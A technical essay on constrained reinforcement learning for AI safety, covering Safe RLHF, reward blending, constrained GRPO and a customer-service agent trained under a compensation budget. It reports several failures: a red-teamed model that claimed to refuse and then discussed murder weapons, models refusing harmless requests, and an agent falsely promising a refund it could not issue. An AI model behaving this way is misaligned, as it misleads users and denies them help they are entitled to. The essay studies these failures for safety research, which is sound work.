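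However, the example exaggerates how much randomness a realistic problem needs, because it treats all risky requests as one state, and a single constraint never requires randomness in more than one state. Suppose ten kinds of risky request arrive equally often, answering any of them does one unit of harm, and the gains in helpfulness run from 1.0 down to 0.1 in steps of 0.1. If the floor allows 4.5 units of harm, the best policy always answers the four most useful kinds, answers the fifth half the time and refuses the rest. A fixed weight of 0.65 on harm produces the same policy except that it always refuses the fifth, for a total gain of 3.4 instead of 3.7. With thousands of kinds of request, this difference would usually be negligible, and the main difficulty would be finding the right weight.

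The coin toss also follows from the threshold, because the optimal policy again does as much harm as the floor allows. A developer who finds any such answer unacceptable has set the floor too low or needs a different kind of constraint.

### Letting the weight move

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by letting the weights change while the policy is in use. In its example, an agent patrols two sites and a base between them. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From a site it can stay or return to base, and from the base it must go to one of the sites. Choosing evenly between the available moves is optimal and gives each place a third of the time, but no fixed weights lead to this policy. If both sites have low weights, the agent returns to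 base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If one site has a high enough weight, the agent never leaves it. When the weights balance exactly, every policy earns the same weighted reward, so the optimal policy has no advantage over the others.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to the state. During training, the agent learns the best behaviour for every combination of multipliers. During use, each multiplier rises while the agent is short of the required time at its site and falls while it is ahead. The multiplier thus records the accumulated shortfall, and when it grows large enough the agent switches behaviour. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one, and that the reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks as the multiplier's steps get smaller. In a harder version with four regions and required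 shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

The same rule solves the risky-request example if the multiplier changes between batches of conversations. While λ is below 2, the model answers every risky request, each batch has a harmlessness value of −6/27, and λ rises by 6/27. Once λ passes 2, the model holds back, each batch has a value of 8/27, and λ falls by 8/27. The rises and falls balance when the model answers in four batches out of seven, which gives the optimal averages of 0.889 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Whether someone gets an answer then depends on how much harm the system has recently done to or for other people rather than on a die roll, and that may be no easier to explain.

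Ordinary training with an adjustable multiplier can fall into the same cycle. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the walker switched between walking normally and lying on the ground. This matters for language models because developers release the model they have at the end of training, which may come from either half of the cycle.

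### When the right weight is enough

RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting, or *reference*, model, and this penalty removes the ties that caused the problem above. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the solution for a fixed weight. Each response's probability is proportional to

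(reference probability) × exp((r + λg)/β).

The paper illustrates its own training method on a problem with one prompt and two responses. The more helpful response, which can stand for answering, has helpfulness r = 1 and harmlessness g = −0.7. The other, which can stand for holding back, has r = 0 and g = 0.3. The constraint requires an expected harmlessness of at least 0, which means answering at most 30% of the time. The reference model already answers 30% of the time, and β is 0.05. Answering more often would break the constraint, so the constrained optimum is to stay at 30%.

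With λ = 1, both responses have a blended score of 0.3, so the exponential factors cancel and the formula returns the reference probabilities. Here the right fixed weight recovers the constrained optimum as the only solution. Without the KL penalty, all policies would tie at λ = 1, as in the two-state example.

The exception is narrower than it looks, because β is small and the weight has to be accurate.

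| λ | Probability of answering |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1.05 | 0.14 |
| 1.10 | 0.05 |

A 5% error in the weight nearly doubles the rate of risky answers or cuts it by more than half. A larger β makes this rate less sensitive to the weight. With β = 0.5, a weight of 0.95 gives a probability of 0.32. But a larger β also keeps the model closer to the reference, which limits what training can achieve.

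Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state in *Position* that, for any convex problem, the right weights make the constrained solution a solution of the weighted problem too, and the only one if the objective is strictly convex. The KL penalty makes the objective strictly convex when training can choose any response probabilities. But training a neural network adjusts its parameters instead, so the problem is no longer convex.

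Ramirez and colleagues show how a weighted sum can fail, using the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level. For a level of 0.6, the solution has sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8, and the Lagrange multiplier is 0.75. The weighted sum cos x + 0.75 sin x equals 1.25 there, but only 0.75 at x = π/2. So the constrained solution does not minimise the weighted sum at its own multiplier, or at any other weight. In a CMDP where every policy is available, mixing policies prevents this failure. If a network cannot represent the mixtures, a fixed weight may miss the solution.

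### Stating a level or stating a weight

When the right weight exists, the constraint and the blended reward can produce the same model, but in practice they differ in what the developer has to specify. Li and colleagues' example shows what happens when something else changes.

| Change | Right weight | Probability of answering if λ stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.30 |
| The reference model answers half the time | 1.04 | 0.50 |
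| All harmlessness scores double | 0.5 | Almost 0 |
| All helpfulness scores double | 2 | Almost 1 |

In every row, a floor of 0 allows answering at most 30% of the time. If the harmlessness scores double, a nonzero floor must double too, but a developer can calculate the new floor without training anything. Finding the new weight generally requires already knowing the solution to the problem or making repeated attempts.

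Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that shows how many attempts it can take to tune a fixed weight. The task was to train an image classifier with half of its parameters removed. They needed seven complete training runs, adjusting the weight between runs, to get within one percentage point of the target, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried produced 70%, while a method with an adjustable multiplier did so across a wide range of step sizes. Neither test involved a language model.

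Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a constraint makes developers more accountable. If a developer promises a certain level of harmlessness, other people can check it, and lowering it is a visible decision. Lowering the weight on harmlessness in a blended reward has the same effect but can look like routine tuning. This seems right, but it is an argument for publishing and testing a level, which a developer who trains on a blended reward could also do. They accept that weights may suit soft preferences better, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data.

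The weighted reward handles a uniform shift in harmlessness scores better than the constraint does. If every harmlessness score rises by 0.2, the blended scores of both responses rise equally, so the weighted solution stays at 30%. But the harmlessness scores are now −0.5 and 0.5, so a floor of 0 allows the model to answer half the time. The floor's effect depends on where zero is on the scale, so comparisons alone are not enough to set it.

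### Can one reward express every goal?

Reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. If this is true without qualification, some scalar reward could always replace the constraints, which would then be only a convenience. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems that begin with constraints.

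In the two-state example, with the states and discount factor unchanged, the expected total of any reward, even one unrelated to r or g, changes linearly with k, so either p = 0 or p = 1 maximises it, or every policy ties. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reviews a 2021 test of what rewards can express, in which a reward captures a set of acceptable policies only if each of them scores strictly higher than every unacceptable one. If p = 1/2 is the only acceptable policy, no reward meets this condition. The KL-penalised objective does select a mixture, but it isn't a reward in Sutton's sense, because the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities as well as on what happens.

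In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a set of preferences between random courses of events, and prove that a reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Two axioms require the preferences to be complete and free of cycles. A third concerns how delay affects the strength of a preference. Constraints can violate the other two, independence and continuity.

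*Independence* means that if A is better than B, then an even chance of A or C is better than an even chance of B or C. Their counterexample, adapted to an assistant, uses an answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and a refusal that scores 0 and 1. A answers half the time, B always answers and C always refuses. Average harmlessness must be at least 0. A is better than B because A averages 0.5 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, which is permitted, while B averages −1 for harmlessness, which is not. When each is mixed evenly with C, the mixture with A averages 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and the mixture with B averages 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures are permitted and the one with B is more helpful, so the preference reverses.

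*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This can fail when A only just meets the harmlessness constraint, because even a tiny chance of a harmful C makes the gamble impermissible.

Whether these violations count against constraints or against the hypothesis depends on how compelling the axioms are. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that expressing a goal as a reward forces it to obey all five axioms, and that designers should ask each time whether this is appropriate. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the example of an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk below a survivable limit. Its best policy may be to forage half the time, which no single reward can represent. The paper also concedes that several drives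 alone don't refute the hypothesis, since a fixed formula can combine them into one reward and the state can include weights that change with circumstances.

Violating independence is a real drawback for safety. In the assistant example, adding refusals elsewhere makes it acceptable to answer every time in the remaining cases, so what is acceptable depends on the wider mix, as it did in the two-state problem. Someone who objects to this can keep independence and give up continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies preferences with an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. No single reward can represent these preferences, but a pair of rewards can, if the agent maximises the first and uses the second only to choose between policies that tie on the first. The paper shows that optimal policies in this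 setting keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary MDPs that constrained problems lose.

If harmlessness comes first, this rule makes the model in the two-state example hold back every time, whatever the mix of conversations. That is a clearer notion of safety than a coin toss. But if harmlessness is a graded score, two replies rarely tie exactly, so the model would accept any loss of helpfulness for the slightest gain in harmlessness. The rule is better suited to a short list of catastrophic outcomes than to a scale on which annotators rate every reply.

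In practice, the policy in constrained training still learns from a single reward at any moment, r + λg, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods remain useful. A second process adjusts λ as measured harmlessness moves above or below the floor.

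## Safe RLHF in 2023: a harm constraint on single responses, tested against fixed blends

Safe RLHF, from 2023, sets a required level of safety for the model's responses as a whole. Meta and OpenAI have each published a formula more elaborate than r + λg for combining helpfulness and safety into one training reward, but neither formula sets such a level.

### Two formulas from industry

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on its models of that name, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta trained two because the qualities can conflict, so it might be hard to train one model to score both well. Each model gives a score between 0 and 1. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. Meta then rescaled the result and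 subtracted the usual KL penalty.

On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. Extra safety above the cutoff does not increase the reward on these prompts, and extra helpfulness does not increase it on tagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the cutoff were unsafe, but 45% of unsafe responses scored above it and would get their full helpfulness score as the reward on an untagged prompt. The rule can also rank an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 above a safe one with a helpfulness score of only 0.05.

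OpenAI multiplies the scores instead. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method used for GPT-5 in which

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a severe violation of the content policy has a safety score of 0. A refusal can score well for helpfulness if it includes an explanation and safe alternatives. Of the three earlier answers to the dangerous request, the full answer (0.9 for helpfulness, 0.1 for safety) has a product of 0.09, the bare refusal (0.1 and 1.0) has 0.10, and the partial answer (0.5 and 0.9) has 0.45. A weighted sum with λ = 0.5 would give the full and partial answers the same score, 0.95, so the product penalises a very low score on either quality much more heavily.

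The stated aim of the method is to maximise helpfulness within safety constraints, but its reward multiplies the two scores, so a higher score on one can still make up for a lower score on the other. A response with helpfulness 1.0 and safety 0.6 gets the same reward as one with helpfulness 0.6 and safety 1.0. Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, comparing it with a matched model trained either to comply or to refuse. The new model was safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the request might be innocent or malicious, and about as safe on the rest. Since the two models differed in their whole safety training, the test does not show whether a product works better than a sum or a constraint.

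### A cost with a meaningful zero

A constraint on harm needs a score with a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone cannot provide. Dai and colleagues therefore collected three kinds of judgement for Safe RLHF, following the scheme used for *BeaverTails*. Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness.

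Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness rankings and 66.53% of safety rankings, but on only 61.65% of single overall preferences. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements they sampled but under 80% of the overall preferences. Separating the questions probably helped, but it does not guarantee high agreement. The *BeaverTails* annotators also ranked the two qualities separately, and they agreed only about as often as the people who gave a single preference in Safe RLHF.

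The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together trained a *cost model*, C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For a pair in which response w is more harmful than response l, the cost model's training loss is

−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w C_w) − log σ(s_l C_l),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and depends only on the difference between the two costs. The other two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe responses below it.

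Suppose both answers in a pair are unsafe. The first term of the loss is 0.31 whether their costs are 5 and 4 or −4 and −5. But the total loss is 0.34 for the first pair of costs and 9.34 for the second, so training pushes both costs above zero, the unsafe side. Dai and colleagues interpret the extra terms as comparisons with an imaginary borderline response with a cost of 0. Under this interpretation, a response with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being judged more harmful than the borderline one.

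The safety labels made the cost model much more accurate. In 85% of the first-round pairs, both answers had the same label, so ranking them gave no direct evidence of where the boundary between safe and unsafe lay. A cost model trained on the rankings alone predicted only 55.4% of the labels correctly. This was little better than guessing, since about half of the first-round responses were unsafe. When the labels were added to the training, the first-round cost model predicted 95.62% of them correctly, and its accuracy on the rankings rose from 69.5% to 74.47%. In the next two rounds, about one predicted label in seven was wrong.

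### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues begin with a strict goal, which is to maximise expected reward while every response to every prompt has a cost of at most zero. A language model gives some probability to almost any string of words, so training on samples can't guarantee this. They replace the strict condition with one on the average:

maximise E[R(y, x)], subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0,

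where x is a prompt, y is the model's response, and d sets how strict the constraint is. The average cost can be at most −d.

The rate of harmful responses that d allows depends on the costs assigned to responses. If every unsafe response had a cost of 5 and every safe one a cost of −5, then d = 0 would allow half of all responses to be unsafe, and d = 3 would allow 20%. Because safe responses have negative costs, making one even safer also allows more harm in other responses without raising the average cost.

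This is the constrained MDP from the 2026 formulation with conversations of one step. The first term in the discounted total has weight γ⁰ = 1 and every later term is zero, so the reward value is E[R] and the cost value is E[C] for any discount factor. Measuring harmlessness as −C turns the constraint into a floor with threshold b = d. Dai and colleagues name the restriction to single-turn conversations as a limitation and propose extending the method to longer ones.

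The discount factor disappears only if the whole response counts as one step. Dai and colleagues train the model token by token and assign the reward and the cost to the last token. If they discounted those scores by 0.99 per token, a harmful 100-token response would keep 37% of its cost and a 200-token one only 14%. A model could then reduce its measured harm by giving longer harmful answers. The objective avoids this problem because it uses the undiscounted scores.

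Training alternates between updating the model and updating the Lagrange multiplier λ. After each step, the multiplier changes according to

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(average cost + d),

where α sets the speed. With α = 0.04 and λ = 1, an average cost that is 2 above the limit raises λ to 1.08. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive. Dai and colleagues also divide the model's combined loss by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier shifts the balance between the two goals without making the updates larger. At λ = 1 each goal has half the weight, and at λ = 4 the cost has 80%.

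### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small chat model built on Meta's first LLaMA model, because it gave both harmless and harmful responses, often to the same prompt. They trained it in three rounds, producing models called Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they sampled three to six responses per prompt from the current model, had annotators judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran the constrained training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the model with prompts designed to provoke harmful responses (*red-teaming*) and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. When asked about the ideal murder weapon in one successful attack, Beaver-v1 said it could not answer and then discussed the merits of knives and guns.

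On a set of evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human evaluators also compared the models' responses in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. Beaver-v3 scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, evaluators would prefer Beaver-v3's response about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

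Most of the evaluation prompts concerned safety, and some came from the same red-teaming sessions as the training prompts, although the researchers kept the two sets apart. The 2.45% rate therefore applies to difficult prompts similar to those used in training, and doesn't predict how the model would handle a new style of attack.

These results show that the whole procedure worked. They don't show how much the constraint contributed, because many other things changed between rounds.

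| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs of responses | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs in which both were unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
| Highest average cost allowed (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight on imitating example answers | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Each round also had its own reward and cost models. An ordinary blended reward might have produced much of the same improvement with the same new prompts and judgements. The developers still had to tune the method by hand, tightening the constraint's limit after the first round where they would otherwise have adjusted a weight.

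### The seven fixed weights

To test the constraint more directly, Dai and colleagues compared it with a blended reward that uses the same two scores. They trained models on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but the gains were still smaller than those from Safe RLHF.

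Two other comparisons tested the data and the cost model. Ordinary RLHF, trained on single overall preferences between the first-round responses, made the model much more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. Replacing the cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier also improved harmlessness much less. A developer who copied only the adjustable multiplier might miss part of the benefit, because the rankings gave the model a direction for improvement that a safe-or-unsafe label doesn't provide.

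The seven weights form a coarse grid. The best two were 1 and 2, and the next one up was 5. In the two-response example from the previous section, a 5% error in the weight nearly doubled the rate of risky answers. A weight of 1.4 or 3 might have matched Safe RLHF, and theory suggests that a suitable weight often exists when there is a KL penalty, but seven full training runs were not enough to find one.

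A more informative test would run the constrained method first, then train again with the weight fixed at the multiplier it found. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, did this with a small model that answers questions about images. The constraint limited harmful assistance to 10% of responses to harmful requests, as measured by an automatic scorer. The multiplier rose to about 2 before settling at 1.42. In a separate test on adversarial prompts, the constrained model gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time. A fixed weight of 2 gave a statistically indistinguishable 8.1%. A fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as training with no limit (12.2%).

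A fixed weight could match the constraint, but the obvious choice, the multiplier's final value, did not. The right value also depended on the scorer. With a different scorer, a weight of 2 gave 9.7% harmful responses, while a constrained run with corrected scores gave 7.1%. These figures all come from single training runs, which vary a good deal. When Han repeated the first constrained experiment with two other random seeds, the limit reduced harm by 5.7 percentage points in one and by only 0.2 in the other, so the poor result at 1.42 may be partly due to chance.

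Later tests of Safe RLHF on other models have been less favourable. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares it with several alternatives, including Reward Soup, which trains one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness and then merges their parameters. Liang, Hsu and colleagues scored the results with the Beaver project's reward and cost models, reversing the sign of the cost so that higher is better on both measures.

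| Starting model | Safe RLHF: helpfulness | Safe RLHF: harmlessness | Reward Soup: helpfulness | Reward Soup: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | 5.04 | 0.46 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.58 | 5.44 | 1.81 | 5.57 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.69 | 1.69 | −1.81 | 2.90 |

Safe RLHF did better on both measures for the smallest model and worse on both for the other two. With GPT-4o as the judge, Reward Soup was better on both measures for the smallest model and for Mistral-7B, and the 8B result was mixed. Liang and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF overemphasizes harmlessness and makes models overcautious. Overcaution can't fully explain the Mistral result, where the model was both less harmless and less helpful, so the training may have gone badly. Average harmlessness is also an odd way to rank a constrained method, because the method's objective doesn't favor exceeding the harmlessness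 limit when that reduces helpfulness. A fairer test would compare helpfulness among models that meet the same limit. Even so, these results make it hard to generalize from the seven-weight experiment to all blends.

### The objective since 2023, and constrained GRPO

Researchers were still using this objective in 2026. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes it with an explicit KL penalty and trades off reward against cost during text generation, without changing the model's parameters. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat constrained training as a special case of training against an opponent that chooses the weights from a bounded set. They tested their algorithm on a language-model safety task.

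The training algorithm has changed more. Safe RLHF used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that trains additional networks to predict future scores. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not need these networks. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

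Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the effect of a Lagrange multiplier. In Han's setup, the basic reward on a harmful request is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the response gives harmful help. Subtracting the penalty λp gives 1 − (1 + λ)p. Suppose a group has two responses, with p = 0.1 and p = 0.5. At λ = 0 their scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and at λ = 4 they are 0.5 and −1.5. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, so raising λ by any amount does not make training on those responses more cautious.

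When the reward and the cost measure different things, the multiplier doesn't cancel completely, but its effect is distorted. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that combining the scores first multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its own score and divides it by that of the combined score. For example, if reward and cost have equal weights and are uncorrelated, but reward varies ten times as much within the group, reward will have ten times the influence. Their solution is to normalise the two scores separately and combine them afterwards:

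advantage = λ_R × (normalised reward) − λ_C × (normalised cost),

where the weights add up to 1.

In a driving simulation, Girgis and colleagues set limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. On real scenes, separate normalisation scored 0.774 overall, compared with 0.743 when they combined the scores first and between 0.445 and 0.623 for four versions with fixed weights. But the car stayed within the drivable area in only 92.8% of scenes, below the 99% training target. On a second set of synthetic scenes, a constrained version of PPO did slightly better, scoring 0.536 to 0.516. In another experiment, they trained language models to give short answers to school maths problems, with correctness as a constraint. The largest model was right 88.7% of the time with separate normalisation, 73.1% with the scores combined first and 89.1% with constrained PPO.

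Separate normalisation changes the problem, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. If the costs in a group are 0 and 0.01, they end up as far apart after normalisation as costs of 0 and 1 would. Training may then push strongly to remove trivial differences in harm. Another option is to subtract the average without dividing, which keeps the multiplier's intended effect. Han tested both options with a second scorer, running each three times.

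| Training method | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limit on harm | 8.9% |
| Standard GRPO with a limit, scores combined first | 10.2% |
| Separate normalisation with a limit, original scorer | 7.6% |
| Separate normalisation with a limit, corrected scorer | 4.8% |
| No division with a limit, original scorer | 11.9% |
| No division with a limit, corrected scorer | 6.1% |

The version without division was slightly less safe than separate normalisation, but it moved the model about half as far from its starting point.

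The table also shows how much the results depend on the scorer. Comparing responses within a group only requires the scorer to rank them correctly, but the multiplier depends on the average score, so that must be accurate too. Han's experiments had a second constraint, which limited refusals of harmless requests to 10%. The scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the constraint appeared to be violated when the true rate was about 2%. Its multiplier kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing, which worked against the limit on harm. Han corrected the scores using a few hundred responses labelled by another AI model.

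The opposite error, underestimating harm, can disable a constraint. When Han cubed the first scorer's probabilities, which lowers them without changing their order, the limit appeared to be met almost from the start. The multipliers fell to zero, and the rate of harmful responses was 12.2%, no better than without a limit. Safe RLHF depends on its cost model in the same way. If the model underestimated every cost by 3, a limit of −3 would permit a true average cost of 0.

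*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate normalisation to robot arms that must complete tasks without hitting obstacles. It measures cost as the average predicted chance of contact over the 16 riskiest steps of each attempt, instead of adding up every step's cost. On its main simulated benchmark, the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best alternative.

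A low rate of harm is not hard to achieve on its own in language models. Han found that instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful responses to 5.0%, almost the same as the best constrained result. But the instructed model also refused 25% of the harmless requests in a held-out test, compared with 4% for the constrained model.

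## A dialogue agent: what counts as a state and what counts as an action

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of single responses, but some limits apply to whole conversations. For instance, a food-delivery company might want to compensate customers in at most 30% of complaints. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent under this limit at the Chinese company Meituan.

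### A complaint about cold food

In one example conversation, a customer complains that a chocolate pudding arrived cold. The state is the transcript so far, which at first contains only the agent's instructions and this message. The action has three parts: the agent's private reasoning, its reply, and a decision either to keep chatting or to issue a voucher. The customer's next message completes the new state.

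The cost function assigns 1 to issuing a voucher and 0 to chatting. The agent may issue only one voucher per conversation, so without discounting the expected cost is the share of conversations with a voucher. Gao and colleagues try to keep this share below 30%, although their formula includes a discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a voucher in the fifth reply would add only 0.66 to the cost, so a limit of 0.3 would allow vouchers in 46% of conversations if they were all issued in that reply.

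A second language model plays the customer. The researchers built 43 personas from past conversations, with traits such as patience and willingness to disclose facts. They paired each persona with a demand, which might be a full refund or just an acknowledgement. At the end, the simulated customer rates its satisfaction. A separate evaluator, also a language model, scores each of the agent's turns on matters such as whether it offered compensation before gathering evidence. The training score for a turn is

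final satisfaction + turn score − λ (if the agent issued a voucher).

A PID controller adjusts the multiplier λ based on how far the voucher rate is above the limit, how much excess has built up and how fast the excess is changing. Engineers use this kind of controller to prevent overshooting. Girgis and colleagues showed that normalising the scores after combining them, as this method does, can distort the multiplier's influence. An adjustable multiplier can partly compensate by rising further.

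On the harder of two sets of simulated customers, the results were as follows.

| Agent | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no further training | 1.88 | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, imitating past conversations | 2.15 | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, constrained training | 3.05 | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, constrained training | 2.74 | 30.8% |

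On the easier set, the constrained 14B model issued vouchers in 28.7% of conversations and the 7B model in 34.6%, so only the larger model met the 30% limit. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is less informative than it looks, because the agent's published instructions include controlling costs but not that limit.

Gao and colleagues also trained the 7B model without a penalty. It issued vouchers in 38.8% of conversations, and satisfaction was 2.60, lower than with the constraint. Removing a constraint can't lower the best achievable reward, so either this training fell short of the optimum or the agent earned higher turn scores instead of higher satisfaction. With a fixed penalty, the voucher rate was 24.6% and satisfaction was 2.52, but a smaller penalty might have done better. All these tests ran three times with 80 simulated customers, and the satisfaction ratings also came from the simulator,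 so the results don't show how real customers would react.

The cost here measures spending, not harm in general. In one published conversation, the agent tells an insistent customer, "I will initiate the refund process immediately," although it has been instructed that it can't process refunds. This false promise adds nothing to the cost because the decision attached to it was to keep chatting. The evaluator also gave the conversation full marks for logic. To limit harm with the same set-up, a developer would have to score the reply itself.

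### A token, a response or a turn

Gao and colleagues treat each turn as one step, but there are two other common choices.

| Step | Transition | Where a harm score attaches | What γ discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Add the token to the text; after a reply ends, add the user's message | Usually the reply's last token | Each token of delay |
| Whole response | None, because the episode ends | The response | Nothing |
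| Turn | Add the reply and the user's next message | The reply, judged in context | Each turn of delay |

If each token is a step, the model's choice of token determines the next state within a reply. The next state becomes random when the user speaks, as Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SeeUPO*. A harm score could in principle attach to any token, but single tokens are rarely harmful by themselves. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) puts the whole score on the token that ends the response and sets γ to 1. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) describe safety as a token-level constrained MDP with discounting, but they classify a sentence as safe or unsafe using the model's internal activity at the sentence's last token.

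*CPGD* (2025) treats a whole response as a single action, so the state is the prompt and the episode ends after one response. This is a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem in which actions don't affect later states. It suits Safe RLHF, but it can't represent a clarifying question that makes the next reply safer.

After a 200-token reply, a discount factor of 0.99 per token leaves a score with about 13% of its weight, while 0.99 per turn leaves it with 99%. The per-token factor would have to be about 0.99995 to match.

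No per-token discount factor exactly matches per-turn discounting in every conversation, because replies vary in length. With a factor of 0.99 per token, lengthening the first reply from 50 to 200 tokens reduces the weight of all later harm by 78%. The harmlessness threshold also has to change, because the highest possible harmlessness total is different. If every reply has 200 tokens and only the last token of each reply is scored, moving from 0.99 per turn to 0.99 per token lowers that total from 100 to 0.16.

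Some training methods, such as *VAGEN* (2025), use one discount factor between turns and another between tokens. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the first to 0.95 and the second to 1, so it discounts later outcomes only at the turn level. These factors help estimate how much each decision contributed to the result. A constraint still needs its own definition of total harm, and turns are the more natural unit for it because a reply's length then doesn't affect the weight of later harm.

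The constraint and the training algorithm can use different steps. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, got better results in a simulated shop and a box-pushing puzzle when they trained with each turn as a step instead of each token. They argue that token steps make future scores harder to predict, because the state usually grows by one token but sometimes by a whole message. *VETTA* combined the turn and token levels and did better than either alone on the same shopping task and a set of household tasks. Neither paper tested a harm constraint.

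Moving from single responses to conversations also weakens some training guarantees. GRPO compares each response with the group average, which is fair for single responses. By the fifth turn, though, one conversation may already have gone better than the others, and its next reply then gets credit for earlier successes. Hu and colleagues prove that training on group comparisons can converge for single whole responses if it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but that the usual guarantee fails over several turns. Gao and colleagues' method builds on GRPO, so its results are supported by experiments rather than a proof of convergence. *SeeUPO* restores the guarantee for unconstrained training by updating the last turn first and working backwards.

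### How many transcripts there are

Liu and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, but that number can be large even for a tiny language. Suppose the language has two words and every message is one to three words long, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible messages. Before the agent's first reply, the transcript is one user message, so there are 14 states. Before the second reply it contains three messages, giving 14³ = 2,744 states, and before the third it contains five, giving 14⁵ = 537,824. With 14 possible replies in each state, a policy for three replies needs about 7.6 million probabilities.

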